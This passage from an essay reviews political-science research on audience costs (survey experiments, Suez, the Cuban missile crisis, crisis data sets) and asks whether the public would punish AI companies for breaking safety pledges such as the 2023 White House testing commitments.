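Respondents in these surveys could hardly miss the broken threat. They read about the threat and the retreat within a minute or so, and the surveys by Tomz and by Trager and Vavreck both displayed the main facts again while people answered. In terms of the company example, the surveys measure the audience cost when the chance of detection is 100%. Outside a survey, weeks may pass between a threat and a retreat, and many voters will hear about only one or neither.

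Real presidents also make excuses, and their allies and opponents argue about what happened. Trager and Vavreck accept that this probably gives a president less precise control over his audience cost than their experiment suggests. Their comparison with a lost war may be even less realistic. Respondents learned of 4,000 deaths in one sentence, whereas voters in a real war would see a year of funerals and bad news. That would probably make a lost war less popular than in the survey and weaken the president's incentive to fight.

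Even voters who notice an empty threat and disapprove of it may not change their vote. Trager and Vavreck use approval to represent a president's interests because it is closely related to his chances of re-election. But they also discuss work by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, who found that democratic leaders could expect to stay in office no longer after winning a concession in a crisis than after fighting or staying out, and no longer after winning a war than after losing one. One possible explanation is that foreign crises have little effect on elections. Another is that leaders avoid the wars that would damage them most if they lost.

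Whether disapproval leads to punishment is just as uncertain for a company. Suppose an AI developer has a million paying customers, and breaking a pledge raises disapproval among them by 16 percentage points, as in Tomz's survey, so that 160,000 more customers disapprove. If one in 50 of them cancels, the company loses 3,200 customers, and if one in five cancels, it loses 32,000. The survey result is the same in both cases, but the prospect of the larger loss might be enough to make the company keep its word.

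A voter angry with a president has to wait for the next election and then weigh one empty threat against everything else the president has done. An AI company's customer can leave at any time over a broken safety pledge, but may have to rebuild software that depends on the company's model, or accept a worse model from a competitor that never made the pledge.

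## Whether people punish the broken word or the policy

A customer who cancels after an AI company skips a promised safety test may be angry about the broken promise, or may think that AI models should be tested. Only anger about the broken promise gives a pledge its force. The inconsistency cost is the part of public disapproval that comes from the speaker breaking a promise, and policy disapproval is the part that comes from disliking the act itself, whatever the speaker said beforehand.

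Political scientists studying threats of war have partly separated people's dislike of a broken promise from their dislike of the policy itself. Their results suggest that people do dislike a broken promise as such, but less than the early surveys implied, and that a good excuse can remove much of that dislike.

### Disliking the threat itself

Tomz's comparison between an empty threat and staying out controls for disapproval of inaction, because the president does nothing for the invaded country in either case. But the president who made the threat both threatened war and broke his word. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that audiences can punish him for both. They call the penalty for threatening force a belligerence cost.

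Kertzer and Brutger designed an experiment to separate the belligerence cost from the inconsistency cost. They concluded that the usual experiments may exaggerate the public's dislike of inconsistency, and that the relative size of the two costs depends heavily on who the leader's supporters are. For example, a president whose supporters oppose most wars might lose their approval as soon as he makes a threat, so backing down later does him little further harm.

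Tariffs are a more extreme case. In the experiment behind *Trade Rage*, Americans read about a president facing a trade deficit with China, Canada or an unnamed country. He either left things as they were, threatened tariffs and backed down, or threatened tariffs and imposed them. Respondents rated him lower for making the threat but generally supported backing down from it. People might respond similarly to a company that withdrew an unpopular promise.

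*What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) also finds that the stories in earlier surveys mix up separate costs, and its subtitle lists incompetence alongside belligerence and inconsistency. Voters may think that a president who drops a threat is bad at his job. If so, a company could escape some of the penalty by looking competent while breaking its word.

Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) argues that survey respondents dislike inconsistent politicians in general, so a story about an inconsistent president primes them to disapprove whatever the subject is. On this view, the drop in approval is poor evidence that voters worry about their country's reputation abroad. That is a problem for the usual explanation of audience costs, but it makes it somewhat more plausible that they apply to AI companies, because a general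 dislike of inconsistency could extend to chief executives, whereas a concern for national honour could not.

A belligerence cost probably has no equivalent for safety pledges, because few people would resent a company for promising to test its models. Anyone using the war experiments to predict how people would react to a broken safety pledge should therefore leave out any part of the penalty that comes from disliking threats.

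### People who already have an opinion

Someone with firm views about a policy may not care much whether it breaks a promise. *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2014) tested this in a randomized survey experiment that told some respondents their leader's trade policy broke an international agreement. The news affected respondents with no opinion on trade, but those who had said they supported or opposed free trade barely reacted.

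This makes sense if people judge the policy first. A voter who wants protection from imports is glad to have it, even if the government had to break an agreement. A voter who wants free trade is already angry about the new tariff, so the broken agreement can't lower their approval much further. If a quarter of the public has no opinion on trade, and a broken agreement lowers approval by 20 points among them but doesn't affect anyone else, the audience cost across the whole public is only 5 points.

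The same could happen with AI. People who think AI companies are reckless would condemn an untested release whether or not the company had promised to test the model, and enthusiasts might be glad to get the model sooner. The promise would matter mainly to people in between, who may also be the least likely to hear that the company broke it.

Tomz's results seem to point the other way. He found larger audience costs among politically active citizens, who presumably have more opinions than most people. The difference may be that his story was about an unnamed country invading another. Even a very active citizen has no settled view about an imaginary war, but may well have one about free trade. If so, audience costs for AI pledges could shrink as the public makes up its mind about AI.

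A survey experiment by Thomson on a representative sample of adults also found that people's policy preferences can outweigh their preference for a consistent leader. Respondents did not punish a leader who backed down from a military commitment in a crisis that posed no threat to them. This is hard to reconcile with Tomz's finding that the penalty was larger when American interests were not at stake. But Thomson's respondents did punish leaders who went back on threats of economic sanctions, and more heavily than in military disputes, so people evidently dislike inconsistency on issues other than war too.

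Opinions about the leader seem to matter less than opinions about the policy. In January 2017, during the presidential transition, Miles Evers, Aleksandr Fisher and Steven Schaaf ran an experiment on 1,991 Americans, which they described in Good Authority's *If Trump backs down from his latest Iran threat*. The leader in their story was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or "the president". He stayed out of a conflict, made a threat and backed down, or made a threat and backed down citing new intelligence. Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for backing down.

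If customers are like voters in this respect, a company can't rely on its admirers to forgive a broken pledge. But the evidence for equal treatment is not very precise. Three leaders and three actions make nine groups of roughly 220 people each, so comparing the parties' reactions to Trump alone means using about 110 people from each party in each group. A moderate difference between the parties could easily go unnoticed.

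### Breaking a promise to stay out

In his first inaugural address, in 1861, Abraham Lincoln promised not to invade the Southern states. Confederate forces bombarded Fort Sumter in April. Later that month, Lincoln wrote that he did not intend to invade Virginia, "as I understand the word invasion". By the end of June he had authorized an attack on Southern forces at Manassas Junction, in Virginia.

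*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) uses Lincoln's reversal to point out a gap in the research. If voters dislike inconsistency, they should punish a leader who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it ("backing in"), as well as one who makes an empty threat ("backing out").

Most AI safety pledges are more like Lincoln's promise than like a threat. The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous is an obvious example. Even a promise to test every model before release is a promise of restraint, because the company is promising not to release an untested one.

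Levy and colleagues recruited 2,226 Americans through Mechanical Turk between June and August 2014. The sample was younger and better educated than the general public, but the results were similar among men and women and at different levels of education. Everyone read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. The US president said either that the United States would stay out of the conflict or that he would send military forces if the attack continued. The attack continued, and he either sent forces or didn't. In some versions he changed course after receiving new information. The story ended there, so casualties, victory or defeat couldn't influence people's judgement.

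| What the president said | What he did | Approval, no reason given | Approval, after new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | – |
| Would send forces | Stayed out (backed out) | 29% | 65% |
| Would send forces | Sent forces | 53% | – |
| Would stay out | Sent forces (backed in) | 41% | 51% |

Each figure comes from between 365 and 378 people. When the president gave no reason, backing out lowered his approval by 22 points (95% confidence interval 16 to 30) and backing in lowered it by 12 points (4 to 19). The difference between the two penalties is only just statistically significant.

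Respondents were about equally happy with a president who kept his word, whether he stayed out (51%) or went to war (53%), so a general dislike of war or of inaction is unlikely to explain the two penalties. Many people apparently mind when a leader breaks a promise of restraint, even if they would have accepted the same act had the leader announced it. This is the most useful result in this literature for thinking about AI pledges.

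The 12 points are not quite an audience cost in the strict sense, because the comparison is with a president who threatened war and then went to war. An AI company that makes no safety pledge usually says nothing, rather than announcing that it intends to be careless. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that silence might produce a different response, but their experiment did not include a president who said nothing and then sent forces. Approval of that president could have been higher or lower than 53%.

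Levy and colleagues also asked respondents to rate the president's opening statement before telling them what he did next, which could have inflated both penalties by making a reversal more jarring. When they repeated the survey on a smaller sample without that question, the results were substantially the same.

### Why the broken promise cost less

Levy and colleagues had no firm prediction about which kind of inconsistency would cost more, and they offer two possible explanations for the result.

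One explanation is that people assume a president has a reason for going to war after promising not to. Levy and colleagues asked the respondents who had read no excuse for the reversal whether they thought new information had caused it. People were 8 percentage points more likely to think so when the president had gone to war after promising to stay out than when he had stayed out after promising to fight.

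Their other explanation concerns the wording. The president in the story threatened to send forces if the attack continued, but his promise to stay out had no conditions. Levy and colleagues think respondents more likely added an unspoken "at this time" to the promise than took it as permanent. If so, a president who later joined the war had not clearly broken his word.

They did not test this, but they suggest comparing "we will not intervene" with "we will not intervene at this time" and with a promise never to intervene under any circumstances. If the explanation is right, a company that promises not to release untested models may benefit from similar unspoken qualifications. Customers might assume the promise lasts only while testing is affordable, or while competitors also test. A company that wanted to commit itself more firmly could rule out such readings by stating how long the promise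 lasts and what, if anything, would end it.

Kertzer and Brutger's belligerence cost suggests a third explanation. Suppose that respondents dislike inconsistency equally in both directions, and also dislike threats of war. The president who backs out is guilty of both, so his penalty is the inconsistency cost plus the belligerence cost. The president who backs in is guilty only of inconsistency, and the president he is up against in the comparison is the one who made a threat. His penalty is therefore the inconsistency cost *minus* the belligerence cost. With I for the inconsistency cost and B for the belligerence cost:

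I + B = 22

I − B = 12

The solution is an inconsistency cost of 17 points and a belligerence cost of 5. On this account, people minded the broken promise of restraint just as much as the empty threat, and the penalty for the empty threat was larger (22 points against 12) because they also disliked threats. The data can't show whether this is correct, because the arithmetic assumes that inconsistency is equally costly in both directions. But since it could be correct, the smaller penalty for backing in is weak evidence that people take promises of restraint less seriously.

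A broken promise may affect more than approval. Levy and colleagues also asked whether the president was competent, whether he had hurt the reputation of the United States, and whether other countries would believe American threats and promises in future. Backing out raised the share of negative answers to all three questions by more than 30 points compared with staying out. Backing in raised the share who thought him incompetent by only 8 points and had little effect on views of the country's reputation. But it did as much damage as backing out to the belief that other countries would trust future promises.

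Levy and colleagues describe these follow-up results as a first cut, partly because the three questions overlap. Still, the results raise the possibility that an AI company could break a safety pledge, keep most of its customers, and find that nobody believes its next one. This would hurt a company that expects to need more pledges, perhaps to reassure a government or persuade a rival to slow down, but it would matter much less to one that had already gained what it wanted.

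### How much a good reason helps

Excuses had a large effect. Some respondents read that the president had received new information suggesting that his original plan was not in US interests, and that military experts agreed. With this justification, 65% approved of backing out, 14 points more than approved of staying out from the start. Approval of backing in rose to 51%, only 2 points below approval of a president who had threatened war and carried it out. The confidence interval for that 2-point difference runs from a penalty of 9 points to a benefit of 6, so a modest penalty may have remained.

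The political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz had tested the same kind of excuse in a 2012 experiment. In that experiment, Levy and colleagues report, 39% of respondents approved of a president who backed down after citing new information, compared with 33% for one who never got involved. The difference was not statistically significant, so the later study's 14-point reward may be unusually large. In *Is There a Trump Effect*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf found that Trump lost no approval among Democrats or Republicans if he cited new intelligence, and that even Democrats who doubted his credibility accepted the justification.

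Some or all of the 14 points could reflect approval of a policy that now looked wise, rather than a reward for changing one's mind. The people who read the excuse learned that experts opposed the war. The people who read that the president stayed out from the start did not learn this, and if they had, many more than 51% of them might have approved.

The same problem affects the finding that the penalty for backing in disappears when the president has an excuse. Respondents who read the excuse learned that experts supported sending forces, but those who read about a president carrying out his threat did not. Suppose the same advice would have raised approval of that president from 53% to 63%. Backing in with the excuse would then have lowered approval by 12 points, the same as without it. A fair test would give both presidents the same information, so that only their promises differed.

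The excuse was also unusually easy to believe. Respondents read that the president had received the information and that experts agreed with him, so they had no reason to suspect that he had made it up. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested new intelligence and expert agreement separately, and each reduced the penalty, though intelligence reduced it slightly more. As Good Authority points out, members of Congress and the news media usually argue about a real president's justification. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf did not include such arguments in their experiment. A rival or former employee might likewise contradict an AI company that claimed to have found a test unnecessary.

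Patell and Guest doubt whether American voters would punish a government for breaking a promise not to use powerful AI against other countries. Levy and colleagues found that Americans do mind a broken promise of restraint when they know of no reason for it. But Patell and Guest worry most about a breach that appears to benefit the United States. That case closely resembles the story in which new information showed that joining the war was in US interests, where the penalty was close to zero.

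An excuse that often works can make a pledge less credible even before anyone breaks it. In the earlier example of a hasty AI company, an audience cost of 15 kept the company from making a pledge it didn't intend to keep, because it would have gained only 12 from the pledge. If the company expects to have a convincing excuse half the time, its expected audience cost falls to 7.5, and the false pledge becomes worthwhile again.

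A public that accepted no excuses would also cause problems, though. New evidence sometimes shows that a safeguard is useless, and a company should then be able to drop it without losing customers. But outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company is dropping a safeguard because it is useless or just to release its model sooner.

### The same experiment with an AI company

A matching experiment on AI pledges would need only a short story about an unnamed company that is about to release a powerful model. The researchers would vary three details at random:

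- whether the company had publicly promised to have outside experts test its models before release, or had never mentioned such testing;
- whether it had the model tested or skipped the test;
- if it skipped the test, whether it gave no reason, cited new evidence that the test was unnecessary, or said that a rival had already released a similar model.

A company that carries out the test needs no excuse, so the design has eight groups of respondents. To isolate the audience cost, the researchers would compare people who read that the company skipped a test it had promised with people who read that it skipped a test it had never promised. Both groups must read the same reason for skipping it. This avoids the problem in the war experiments, where only the president who changed course had the benefit of the new information.

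Suppose that approval came out as follows among people who read no excuse. The numbers are invented.

| | Model tested | Test skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Company promised the test | 73% | 41% |
| Company never mentioned it | 68% | 53% |

Approval of a company that never promised anything falls from 68% to 53% when it skips the test, so policy disapproval is 15 points. Approval is 41% if the company had promised to run the test, which makes the audience cost a further 12 points.

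The company also gains 5 points of goodwill if it makes the promise and keeps it. Skipping the test therefore lowers goodwill by 32 points after a promise (from 73% to 41%) and by 15 points without one. The 17-point difference, called the inconsistency cost, is how much the promise adds to the company's incentive to run the test. It is larger than the audience cost here because people like the promise, whereas in the war experiments a dislike of threats would raise the audience cost.

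A survey has to be large enough to find such a difference. With a conventional 5% significance level, and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between 53% and 41%, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.53 × 0.47 + 0.41 × 0.59) / 0.12² ≈ 267

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection (the power). The terms in the second bracket measure how much individual answers vary. About 270 people per group would be enough, or 2,160 in all, slightly fewer than Levy and colleagues recruited.

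Assuming a 12-point penalty may be optimistic. A 2023 replication of Kertzer and Brutger's experiment found an American audience cost less than half the original size. If the penalty for AI companies is only 6 points, the survey needs nearly 1,100 people per group. Testing the excuses takes more people than detecting the basic penalty, because researchers have to compare two penalties. They would need about 540 people in each of four groups to detect that an excuse removes a 12-point penalty completely, and about 2,150 per group to detect that it halves the penalty.

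The excuse that a rival has released a model is probably the most important one to test. In the war experiments, the presidents cited intelligence or the national interest, which are reasons to think the original plan was mistaken. A rival's release doesn't make an untested model any safer, but it does mean that every week of testing costs the company sales. If customers also accept this excuse, the penalty for breaking the pledge would disappear just when the company was most tempted to break it.

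Chaudoin's result is a reason to ask people for their views on AI testing before they read the story, to see whether only the undecided react. It would also help to describe the promise in one survey and the skipped test in another a few weeks later. Respondents who had forgotten the promise by then would be in much the same position as most of a company's customers.

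## What the record of international crises shows

Survey respondents punish a hypothetical president for making an empty threat, but this doesn't prove that real voters do the same or that real leaders worry about it. In *The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for evidence of both in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any.

They focused on democracies that had threatened authoritarian states, and chose the crises that audience-cost theory ought to explain most easily, such as those with a clear ultimatum. The ideal evidence would be a case in which the public opposed military action before the threat and then punished the leader for not carrying it out. They found no clear example.

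### Four doubtful premises

According to Snyder and Borghard, audience costs can have a significant effect on a crisis only if four things are true:

1. Leaders want to lock themselves in, so they make threats that are clear enough for the public to hold them to.
2. Voters care a great deal about whether a leader's actions match his words, apart from whether they like the policy.
3. Backing down after a threat costs a leader much more than looking weak would have cost him anyway.
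4. The government that receives the threat understands all this and expects it to matter.

They reject all four. On lock-in, they rely partly on a 1977 study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no twentieth-century crisis in which a threat committed a state that wasn't committed already. Leaders were usually vague about what would provoke them and what they would do. Those who issued unambiguous ultimatums had almost always decided to fight.

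Leaders have good reasons to be vague. A threat is partly a way to find out how much the other side will risk, and a leader who has committed himself to a specific response can't act on what he learns. Vagueness also makes it easier to retreat, because he can say that the opponent's action wasn't the kind he had in mind, or that he had only meant some minor measure, such as boycotting the opponent's Olympics. He may still face some penalty, since even a vague threat lowered the president's approval somewhat in Trager and Vavreck's survey.

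The Iran hostage crisis shows why it is hard to separate an audience cost from the cost of looking weak. Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The following April, President Carter said that if new sanctions failed, the only step left would be some sort of military action. A rescue mission failed a week later. Carter took no further military action, and he lost the election that November.

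The public wanted tougher action before Carter threatened it, and would probably have been just as angry if he had never made the threat. In early April, before he made it, 71% of Americans agreed that the United States had been at the Ayatollah's mercy and looked weak and helpless, and 70% agreed in December. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints about a gap between Carter's threats and his actions, although no pollster had asked about it.

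Psychologists have found that people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is, and to explain its behaviour by its character instead of the pressures on it. In 1959, Mao Zedong reportedly took criticism of China in the Indian press as a sign that India's government supported Tibetan rebels. A leader who makes that mistake is unlikely to realise that an Indian prime minister has made it harder for himself to back down by stirring up the same press.

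### Suez, 1956

In July 1956 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal, which a British and French company had been running. The British and French governments, led by Anthony Eden and Guy Mollet, secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt so that they would have a pretext for seizing the canal. Israel attacked on 29 October. Britain and France then gave both sides 12 hours to pull back ten miles from the canal and told Egypt to let British and French troops occupy positions along it. They threatened to intervene in whatever strength was necessary if either side refused.

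Nasser refused. British and French aircraft bombed Egyptian airfields, and several days later a small force landed at the northern end of the canal. The pound was already in trouble, and the United States then threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars from the International Monetary Fund. On 6 November Britain and France stopped fighting and began to withdraw, leaving the canal under Egyptian control.

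Eden seems to have suffered very little at home for accepting the ceasefire. In September, 49% of the British public had opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum and 34% had supported it. A few days after the ceasefire, 53% agreed with Eden's handling of the situation. In December, 53% said it had been right to accept the ceasefire, and 34% would have carried on fighting. Eden resigned in January because of his health, though some hawkish Conservatives may have gently pressed him to go, and his party won a larger majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with Mollet rose from 29% before the crisis to 39% the following March.

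The Conservatives who attacked the retreat had wanted to use force from the beginning. The Labour Party had opposed force, so it had no reason to complain that Eden had used too little. Critics did care about Eden's honesty, and accused him of lying to Parliament about the arrangement with Israel, but they didn't hold the abandoned ultimatum against him.

Snyder and Borghard also report that Nasser cancelled his plans to go into hiding and fight as a guerrilla after he saw films of a huge anti-war rally in Trafalgar Square. Eden's audience made his threat *less* credible, because Nasser could see that many voters would object if Eden carried it out.

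Kenneth Schultz had already offered a general defence of the theory against evidence of this kind in 2001. He argued that the leaders with the most to lose by backing down rarely do it, an effect called strategic selection. According to *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018), his 2012 reply to the critics, *Why We Needed Audience Costs and What We Need Now*, compares audience costs to dark matter. Astronomers can't see dark matter, but they infer that it exists from its pull on things they can see.

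Snyder and Borghard think this defence goes too far. A threat ties a leader's hands only if he risks punishment for not carrying it out. Leaders do sometimes fail to carry out their threats, so researchers can look at what happens to those leaders.

Suez is a better test of audience costs than most retreats because Eden had little choice. Continuing the operation could have caused a currency crisis, so he would probably have withdrawn even if he had expected voters to punish him severely. Strategic selection, the tendency of leaders to avoid retreats they expect voters to punish, doesn't easily explain why voters didn't punish him.

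But Eden had a good excuse, because voters could see that the United States had forced him to back down. In survey experiments, a good excuse removes much of the penalty for backing down. Measuring the audience cost would also require knowing how popular Eden would have been if he had never issued the ultimatum and Nasser had kept the canal, which is impossible. Suez is good evidence that a leader with an excuse can abandon a threat his voters disliked without losing much support, but it is much weaker evidence about a leader who chooses to abandon a popular threat.

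### Cuba, 1962

On 4 September 1962, after a Republican senator had publicized rumours of Soviet missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues" would arise if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles there. He didn't say what he would do if it did. By 16 October he and his advisers were discussing how to respond to missiles that had already arrived. On 22 October he publicly demanded that the Soviet Union remove them and announced a naval blockade. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew them after Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to remove American missiles from Turkey.

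This crisis appears to fit the theory, since a democratic leader committed himself in public and an authoritarian leader gave way. Researchers can also use recordings of Kennedy's private discussions to check what he was worried about.

On 16 October 1962, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said a month earlier that he didn't care about missiles in Cuba. Since he had said he wouldn't accept them, he thought that doing nothing would now increase the risks. This is the closest that anyone in Snyder and Borghard's main cases comes to describing an audience cost. But Kennedy didn't say whether he was worried about American voters, the Soviet Union or his allies, and Snyder and Borghard conclude that he was thinking mainly of the Soviet Union and the allies.

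Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, called the Soviet missiles in Cuba primarily a domestic political problem. He pointed out that the administration had said only that it would act, and suggested that surveillance, a blockade and a further warning might be enough. The administration's vague wording in September had left Kennedy an alternative to attacking Cuba.

A week later, Kennedy's brother Robert told him that he would have been impeached if he had not acted, and Kennedy agreed. But they were talking about the penalty for tolerating Soviet missiles, and a president who had never issued a warning might have faced nearly the same penalty. Even before the missiles were revealed, 70% of Americans wanted tougher action against Cuba.

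The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said that domestic politics had required the September warning, and that nobody seriously believed the Soviet Union would do anything so crazy. The commitment was a response to existing public pressure. An AI company might similarly make a safety pledge to satisfy a public worried about a danger the company considers remote.

Khrushchev thought about American politics, but not in the way the theory requires. He apparently expected Kennedy to keep quiet about the missiles until after the November elections. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned him that the missiles would cause a political explosion in the United States, but Khrushchev went ahead. That was well before Kennedy's September warning, so it doesn't show whether Khrushchev would have ignored a public commitment. The prospect of war with the United States may be enough to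 explain why he backed down in October.

### Leaders who avoid commitments

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012). According to a set of university course notes, *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, he chose great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. He also required evidence that the adversary understood how hard it would be for the democratic leader to back down.

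*Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (Slantchev 2012) breaks Trachtenberg's argument into three claims. The first is that democratic leaders avoid committing themselves in public, because they don't want voters to constrain them and because an open threat could provoke the adversary or alarm other countries. The second is that adversaries take no notice when leaders do make public commitments. The third is that other factors explain the outcomes of crises better than audience costs do.

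Slantchev agrees that other factors matter more in many crises, but he thinks the rest of the argument is inconsistent. He finds it odd that leaders would take so much trouble to avoid public commitments that don't bind them, or that adversaries would ignore commitments that do.

This is a good objection, but it isn't decisive. A leader might avoid open threats because they are provocative, not because he fears his own voters. A commitment might also be real without the adversary noticing, especially if people understand each other's politics as poorly as Snyder and Borghard suggest. That would be the worst outcome in a crisis, because the leader would have to fight an opponent who expected him to yield. It would do less harm with a safety pledge, because a company bound by its pledge would still test its models even if its rivals didn't believe it.

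Slantchev also finds evidence for audience costs in Trachtenberg's own cases. In 1898 Britain and France came close to war over Fashoda, on the upper Nile. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his stern correspondence with France to show an angry public that he was standing firm. Trachtenberg thinks Salisbury did not want to inflame the public further, but accepts that after publishing it he could hardly make even minor concessions. If so, Salisbury had unintentionally committed himself to a firm position. Snyder and Borghard reply that he already had little room to concede, because the public was furious and hardliners in the cabinet were pressing him before he published anything.

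A German case from 1911 is harder for the critics to explain. The foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, made threats over Morocco that aroused nationalist feeling at home. The government then suffered severe political damage for accepting what looked like a humiliating defeat. Snyder and Borghard couldn't find this kind of visible punishment after 1945, and Germany in 1911 was not even a democracy. Still, Germans may have been angry about the defeat itself, as Americans were about the hostages.

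### Whether democracies' threats work better

Fearon suggested that democracies can make more credible threats. If he was right, their threats should succeed more often. Successful threats are easy to observe, so researchers can look for audience costs without finding a leader who was punished.

In an early study, *Audience costs and interstate crises*, Partell and Palmer (1999) compared data on military disputes with data on political systems and found strong support for Fearon's model. They also found that the balance of military strength affected how disputes ended, whereas in the model it has no direct effect once a crisis has begun.

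Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, re-examined the data behind such studies and found a basic problem with the coding. The most widely used data sets contained few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind. For example, if a democracy's navy seizes a foreign fishing boat and the boat's government does not respond, a researcher who treats every unanswered dispute as a win for the country that started it will count this as a successful democratic threat, even though the democracy made no threat.

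Downes and Sechser then used a newer data set, which Sechser had built to record demands backed by threats of force. In those data, democracies' threats were no more successful than those of other states.

Selection might contribute to this result, but it explains it less easily than it explains the lack of punishment. Countries whose threats are more credible may use them to demand more, and so fail just as often. A better defence is that the finding concerns democracy, not audience costs themselves. As Slantchev points out, Fearon's model doesn't specify which political systems produce large audience costs, and the link with democracy was only a working hypothesis. If authoritarian leaders also have to answer to somebody for backing down, their threats could be as credible as those of democratic leaders.

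### Estimating a penalty that nobody pays

Political scientists have tried to measure audience costs by building a mathematical model of a crisis and finding the audience costs that would best explain how countries actually behaved. Similarly, one could estimate how much drivers dislike fines from how much they slow down near a speed camera, even if the camera never catches anyone.

Kurizaki and Whang (2015), in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, estimated audience costs using data from 1919 to 1939. They found that leaders in all kinds of regime faced audience costs, but democratic leaders faced larger ones, sometimes large enough to make war preferable to a concession. Countries were also more likely to give in to a challenger with larger audience costs. They also found evidence of selection, which supports Schultz's explanation for why punishment is so rare. One weakness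 is that they assumed audience costs rise or fall in proportion to a country's democracy score, so their model could not reveal any other pattern.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco dropped this assumption and estimated a separate audience cost for each of 125 countries. Their data cover 179 pairs of countries, month by month, from 1993 to 2007. In each month a pair is at peace, in a crisis or at war, and a country incurs an audience cost if it backs down while its opponent doesn't. The method allowed for leaders to gain by backing down, but every estimate was a penalty.

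They then calculated what would happen if a country's audience cost rose. The table counts each pair of countries twice, once from each side.

| Effect of a larger audience cost | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The country backs down less often | 78% |
| Its opponent backs down more often | 75% |
| The country starts more disputes | 81% |
| Its opponent starts fewer disputes | 84% |
| Peace becomes more likely in the long run | 65% |

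Fearon would have expected most of this, but the increase in new disputes is a surprise. Other researchers, including Kurizaki and Whang, had found that larger audience costs make leaders more cautious about risking a conflict. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco think leaders become bolder because they expect the other side to give way. In both models leaders try to avoid audience costs, but in the first they might do so by not starting disputes, and in the second by starting them and then refusing to back down.

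Democracies had larger audience costs on average, but the relationship was weak. Democracies with long-standing rivals had audience costs similar to those of authoritarian states, such as China, that have legal procedures for removing a leader. States with a free press tended to have larger audience costs, which makes sense if people have to hear about a retreat before they can punish a leader for it.

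These estimates are the best evidence that backing down is costly even though few leaders are visibly punished for it. But they do little to answer Snyder and Borghard. In Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's model, a country incurs the same cost for backing down whether or not its leader had threatened anything, and they deliberately take no position on where the cost comes from. The estimates therefore can't distinguish a country whose voters hate broken promises from one whose voters hate being pushed around. The data also come from a record of military disputes in which threats are only one kind of incident, so some of Downes and Sechser's doubts apply to them too.

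### What selection can excuse

Selection is a good reason not to conclude much from how few leaders have been punished for empty threats, but it doesn't explain well why leaders keep their threats vague. In Fearon's model, a leader who intends to fight benefits from making that as clear as possible, because the opponent may then back down. If real leaders reasoned this way, they would often word their threats to leave themselves no way out, but they seldom do.

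Slantchev answers that leaders are vague because they fear audience costs. He may be right, but then audience costs are mainly a danger that leaders avoid, and they add little credibility to a threat that leaves the leader a way to back down. This claim is considerably weaker than the original theory, and it puts the two sides closer together than the tone of the debate suggests.

Selection also doesn't explain why the fear of breaking a threat appears so rarely in private records. A leader who carried out a threat to avoid being punished would presumably tell someone why. Embarrassment about mixing votes with war doesn't convincingly explain the silence, because during the missile crisis Kennedy's treasury secretary asked in a note whether inaction would hand the House of Representatives to the Republicans. Officials who wrote that could also have written that the president had to act because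 of what he had said publicly.

The records don't show that the fear was absent, though. A president who is afraid of looking weak may be thinking partly about what he said last month, and may not separate the two concerns as carefully as a political scientist would. Kennedy's remark on 16 October reads that way. The most reasonable conclusion is that audience costs exist but are usually small compared with the political damage from an unpopular policy, and that they matter most when the public already wanted the leader to act. Snyder and Borghard come close to this view, since they accept that leaders might sometimes face some penalty for inconsistency.

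The same disagreement leads to different predictions about a promise in domestic politics or business. Suppose a bank promises to stop lending to coal mines. If audience costs are as important as Fearon thought, a bank that intends to keep its promise will name a date and define what counts as a coal mine, because a promise that anyone can check is more convincing. Its directors will sometimes turn down profitable loans because they fear the headlines, and they will say so in their emails. Other banks will believe the promise and plan around it. If the bank resumes lending to coal mines, it will lose many more customers than a bank that never stopped.

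If Snyder and Borghard are right, the bank will make a vague promise, such as to reduce its exposure to coal "over time, where appropriate." Environmentalists will be furious if it makes new coal loans, but almost as angry with banks that make them without having promised anything. Most other customers won't care. Rival banks will watch its lending more closely than its press releases.

Both sides would expect few banks to suffer visibly for breaking such a promise, so counting the ones that did would not settle the argument. It would be more useful to study banks that had to break their promises whatever their customers thought, perhaps because a government ordered them to keep the mines open. But those banks, like Eden, would have a very good excuse, so their customers might be more forgiving than usual.

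## Whether AI pledges are clear enough to be seen as broken

People can punish a company for breaking a pledge only if they can tell that the pledge has been broken. Political leaders usually word their threats loosely enough to leave themselves a way out, and AI companies have similar reasons to keep their pledges vague. One way to judge how vague the pledges are is to check each sentence for who must do what, by when, and what an outsider could verify.

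### What the companies promised

In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would red-team their models, which means having people attack a model on purpose to find out what harm it could do. They also promised to bring in independent experts "for all major public releases of new models within scope". An outsider could check whether a company had named any. But the companies didn't say how many experts they would use or how long the experts would have, and they didn't promise to delay a release if the results were bad.

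The words "within scope" left another gap. As Wang and colleagues explain, the July commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, which then included GPT-4. A company in second place could have kept releasing models without having to test any of them. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. That closed much of the gap, although a company could still release a cheaper, weaker model without testing it.

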